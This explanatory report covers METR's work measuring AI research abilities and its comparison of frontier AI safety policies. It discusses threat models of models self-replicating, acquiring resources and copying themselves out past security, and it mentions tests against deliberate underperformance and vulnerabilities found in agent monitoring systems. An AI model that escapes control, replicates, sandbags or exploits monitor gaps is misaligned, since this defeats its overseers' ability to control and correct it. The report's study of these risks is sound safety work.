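The jump from 62% to 97% may overstate the underlying improvement. If the pass mark on a task is 0.7, a model that improves from always scoring 0.69 to always scoring 0.71 goes from passing none of its runs to passing all of them. The table also doesn't show whether a model is just above the mark or far beyond the best human. It does show that Opus 4.6 almost always did at least as well as the average expert in METR's sample, without best-of-*k*. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, since o3 passes 19% of its runs in Stanford's table and 40% in Kwa and colleagues' paper, and neither source explains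 the difference.

### How researchers study the question now

The best models nearly always reach the pass mark, so it cannot be used to tell them apart. RE-Bench also tests two skills together, writing code and deciding which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests the second skill separately. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while the same second model always writes and runs the code. Each of the eight tasks has a budget of 40 hours on one GPU.

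Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and compared the models with the best human attempt at each. This is a harder standard than RE-Bench's average, although the best of two or three people may not be exceptional. The experts worked through the same coding model but could not use AI to design experiments. The main measure is the GPU time a model needs to reach a given score. If the expert needs 20 hours and the model 10, the model's multiplier is 2.

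Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier for o1 was 0.07, meaning the expert needed only about three hours to match what o1 achieved in 40. Older models such as o1 mostly kept adjusting the settings of their first working solution, much as the RE-Bench agents had. The best models' multipliers have doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. However, the quality of their final results has kept improving at its old rate, doubling about every 15 months, so the recent acceleration is in how quickly models reach a good result.

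TasteVal also tested the objection about visible scores. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, so the model had to devise its own way to judge its progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to make the drop statistically significant, and the test was unfair to the model because the experts had the scoring rule throughout. Even so, the size of the drop suggests that clear scores account for much of the models' success. Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for solutions with a genuinely new component and found none among the models' 540 solutions or the human ones, so these tasks may not require that kind of invention.

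METR still uses tasks as well. Before Claude Opus 5.5 was released, METR (2026) tested it on five tasks, including a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. But in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR's staff now find AI R&D abilities harder to measure.

The alternative is to investigate inside a company whether its research has sped up, as METR did at Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or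 3 times as fast would not have surprised METR's staff. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase. If so, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help.

This approach doesn't extrapolate from a few tasks to a whole research programme, but it still relies on benchmarks. In its main calculation, METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores, and found growth of 1.9 times the earlier rate. When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do, or that Anthropic's earlier scores could have been too low, which would make the recent improvement look faster than it was.

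AI's role is even harder to establish. More computing power or staff could also speed up research, and METR had no decisive evidence that AI was the cause, as EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) pointed out. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) interpreted METR as implying that its full case was stronger than the one it could publish. Outsiders cannot check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

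## What did METR find that company safety policies had in common?

By August 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a frontier AI safety policy, which sets rules for acting on the results of model tests. METR found the same basic plan in all three. Each company would test its models for dangerous abilities, add protections as a model approached a set level of ability (a capability threshold), and hold the model back if the protections were not ready. However, the companies set their thresholds at different points, and some made firmer promises than others. The policies also appeared to have less in common once nine more companies had published theirs.

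### The Seoul commitments and METR's comparison

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul. They promised to assess their models' risks, set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable, explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds, and say what they would do if a model reached one. In the extreme case, they would not develop or release the model. The companies were to publish their policies by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025 (Pistillo, 2025, *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*).

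Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed safety policies when METR published *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) on 29 August. The paper sets excerpts from the three companies' policies side by side under eight headings, each with a short explanation.

| Heading | What the companies shared | How they differed |
|---|---|---|
| Covered threat models | They named abilities that could cause severe harm and set levels that would call for new protections | DeepMind and OpenAI defined levels for cyberattacks and AI R&D; METR quoted none from Anthropic |
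| Model weight security | They would guard a model's weights more closely as it became more dangerous | Anthropic named the kinds of attacker it meant to stop; OpenAI listed measures it might need |
| Model deployment mitigations | They would make a released model harder to misuse, for example by training it to refuse requests | Anthropic's next level required experts to attack the safeguards; DeepMind called its options illustrative |
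| Conditions for halting | They would stop releasing a model, and if necessary stop developing it, until protections were ready | Anthropic promised to plan its finances around a possible pause; DeepMind could add further protocols instead |
| Full capability elicitation | They would try to bring out everything a model could do | OpenAI would test versions fine-tuned for misuse; DeepMind was still equipping its evaluators |
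| Timing and frequency | They would test before release, during training and afterwards | They chose different intervals |
| Accountability | They were open to outside checks | OpenAI promised independent audits; DeepMind was exploring how to involve outsiders |
| Updating | They expected to revise their policies | Anthropic required its board's approval |

The companies based their testing intervals on effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. OpenAI would test again whenever effective compute more than doubled, Anthropic would test after every fourfold increase, and DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase. Anthropic and DeepMind also planned to test roughly every three months to catch improvements made after training.

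METR recorded what the companies had written in their policies. It did not check whether they ran the tests they had promised, or judge whether the safeguards would work.

### Three definitions of dangerous autonomy

All three companies had a threshold related to autonomous replication, but they defined it differently. DeepMind's "Autonomy level 1" described a model that could acquire resources on its own and use them to run and sustain more copies of itself on rented hardware.

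Failure on tests like METR's can show that a model is probably well below this threshold, as it did for GPT-4o on OpenAI's replication tasks. Success is harder to interpret because DeepMind did not say how many copies the model must run, for how long, or how reliably. The tests also leave out much of what would make replication difficult, such as hosting companies closing the agent's accounts.

OpenAI used a scale with four levels:

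- **Low:** the model can take single actions when told to.
- **Medium:** it can reliably chain varied actions together and acquire resources, for example by starting a cloud server or completing a job on the freelance marketplace Fiverr. Alternatively, it can do well-specified coding tasks in a small or artificial codebase.
- **High:** it can do open-ended, novel machine-learning work in a company's real codebase that would be a significant step towards improving itself.
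- **Critical:** it can survive and replicate profitably in the wild with minimal instruction, copy itself out past current security, or do AI research with full autonomy.

METR's general tasks suit the medium level fairly well, although a Fiverr job involves a real customer. The high level is much harder for an outsider to test because it depends on the company's own code and tools. RE-Bench could show that a model was far below this level, but not that it had reached it.

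To rule out the critical level, a tester would have to rule out all three abilities. One of them depends partly on OpenAI's own security, which the company could improve to make it harder for a model to escape. METR listed the low and medium levels under autonomous replication and the high and critical levels under AI R&D, so anyone who reads only the replication excerpts will miss OpenAI's most direct reference to replication.

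Anthropic had the most measurable definition. Under its policy, a model would show "early signs" of self-replication if it had a 50% aggregate success rate on a list of tasks. METR's method could measure this directly, but very different agents can get the same score. One agent could score 50% on ten tasks by always passing the same five and always failing the others, while another could do so by passing each task half the time. If replication requires completing all ten tasks, the first agent can never do it. The second would succeed about once in 1,000 attempts with one try per task, and nearly always if it could keep retrying.

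Anthropic noted that its tasks assumed nobody would intervene to stop the model, which made the threshold an early warning rather than a sign that the model could survive in the real world. A model that reached it would have required ASL-3, Anthropic's next set of safeguards. OpenAI allowed the release of models at medium risk, so it could have released a model able to rent servers and earn money even if the same model triggered stronger safeguards at Anthropic.

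### The first revision

Less than two months after METR's comparison, Anthropic replaced its 50% threshold with a "checkpoint" for autonomous abilities, which would prompt further evaluation but not automatically require stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (15 October 2024) described the new approach as "more flexible and nuanced". Anthropic also lengthened the interval between its routine tests from three months to six. METR's November version included these changes and a new conclusion, but still covered only three companies.

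People on the forum LessWrong disagreed about whether Anthropic had weakened its policy. In a discussion there titled *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, one person objected that employees could now design tests as they went along, and that the final decision lay with a chief executive who had a strong incentive to release models. Another replied that the old policy had not fully specified its tests either. In their reading, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy would only approve or reject a report arguing that a model was below a threshold.

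### Twelve policies instead of three

METR extended the comparison to twelve companies in March 2025 and updated it in December. The comparison now covered nine elements, because METR had split the conditions for halting into one element for release and one for development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists all nine for Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, so subtracting three from an element's December total gives the number of newer policies that contain it.

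| Element | All 12 policies | The 9 newer policies |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 6 |
| Model weight security | 11 | 8 |
| Deployment mitigations | 12 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | 6 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | 5 |
| Full capability elicitation | 7 | 4 |
| Evaluation frequency | 9 | 6 |
| Accountability | 12 | 9 |
| Updating | 12 | 9 |

Only three of the newer policies, those of Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, had every element. The agreement METR saw in 2024 therefore partly reflected which companies had adopted policies first. Those companies also had not reached it independently. Anthropic (2026) credited its own policy, the earliest, with encouraging OpenAI and DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones within months.

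Elicitation was the least common element, which is a serious gap because without it a company may never learn that a model has crossed a threshold. METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had signed the Seoul commitments but had not yet published a policy.

Autonomous replication was also no longer one of the main threats in the policies. OpenAI had moved it to a list of topics for further research, and Anthropic and DeepMind no longer listed it as a separate threat. Of the twelve companies, only Magic, which develops coding models, still listed it separately. Automated AI R&D remained one of the three most common threats, along with biological weapons and cyberattacks. METR had likewise shifted its own testing away from autonomous replication and toward AI R&D.

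### When shared wording hides weak promises

METR counted a policy if it addressed a topic, regardless of how strong its promise was. Among policies with conditions for halting deployment, METR included those of Microsoft, which said it would pause development and deployment if it could not sufficiently reduce a risk, and the South Korean company Naver, which said that "in theory" there may be cases where a system should not be deployed. It also included xAI's, partly because xAI would release a model only if its dishonesty rate was below 50% on a test of whether models lie under pressure. That rule is easy to check, but it would permit the release of a model that lied 49% of the time on the test.

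METR sometimes changed its mind about what to count. Its March 2025 version listed seven companies with conditions for halting development. In December, METR added an eighth, NVIDIA, because NVIDIA's policy mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". METR's index shows no revision of that policy between the two versions, so METR had probably read it more generously.

Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, groups criticisms of these policies under three headings: they are too vague, too narrow and too hard for outsiders to verify. The 2024 thresholds for biological weapons illustrate the vagueness. DeepMind's referred to "significantly enabling" a non-expert, OpenAI's to "meaningfully improved assistance", and Anthropic's to access that would "substantially increase" the risk. The wording is similar, but none of the companies said how much help was enough,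 so two people could see the same test results and disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic later found this difficult. In February 2026 it wrote that its thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution, but found that its uncertainty made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act.

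Pistillo proposes that standards bodies define a common list of precursor abilities, which would indicate that a model was progressing toward a dangerous ability. The proposal would also require companies to make a structured argument that each system was safe. A common list would make policies easier to compare, but Anthropic's experience suggests that companies would also need better tests.

### From voluntary promises to law

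The largest change to any of the three original policies came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic gave up its promise to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had originally committed to stop developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate protections in place before the models reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version METR analysed in December 2025, still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The change made METR's count of policies with conditions for halting out of date within three months.

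Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic has promised to follow some of its industry recommendations only when it is confident that its competitors are doing the same. Firstpost reported that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

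In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that many outsiders who follow the subject closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered such promises worthless. Anthropic's argument about competitors may be correct, but Anthropic also had competitors in 2023. It had hoped governments would be ready to help by the time the requirements became too hard for one company to meet.

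The July policy has a more measurable threshold for AI R&D. A model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold also applies if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the speed of AI progress, plausibly due in large part to automation. Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one, so effective compute that normally grows ninefold in a year would have to grow 81-fold. METR's November estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before is directly relevant to this second test, which no one could settle with any set of agent tasks.

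Some governments now require companies to publish safety frameworks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that covers their thresholds and protections. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice are asked to set measurable levels of risk and to use state-of-the-art elicitation that guards against models doing badly on purpose. Elicitation was the least common element in the twelve policies.

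SB 53 makes it harder for a company to ignore its own framework, but the company still chooses the thresholds. Anthropic meets such legal requirements through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

### METR's own part in the policies

METR introduced the idea of these policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. METR later advised several companies and wrote example frameworks. It therefore had an interest in showing that companies had adopted the idea, and it chose the headings for the comparison. A list of common elements is also a poor way to find what all the policies lack, such as estimates of how likely each harm is, which Pistillo suggests they could include.

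However, METR quoted the policies at length, so readers can judge the wording, and its later tables show which companies left elements out. Its index links to a critique by the Federation of American Scientists, which found the thresholds underspecified and the protections not conservative enough. METR states in *Published company policies*, a newer version of the index, that its "indexing these documents should not be considered an endorsement of their substance."

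METR has since begun to examine how Anthropic assesses and manages risk in practice. It reviewed the section on automated R&D in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Separately, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents and found several new vulnerabilities.
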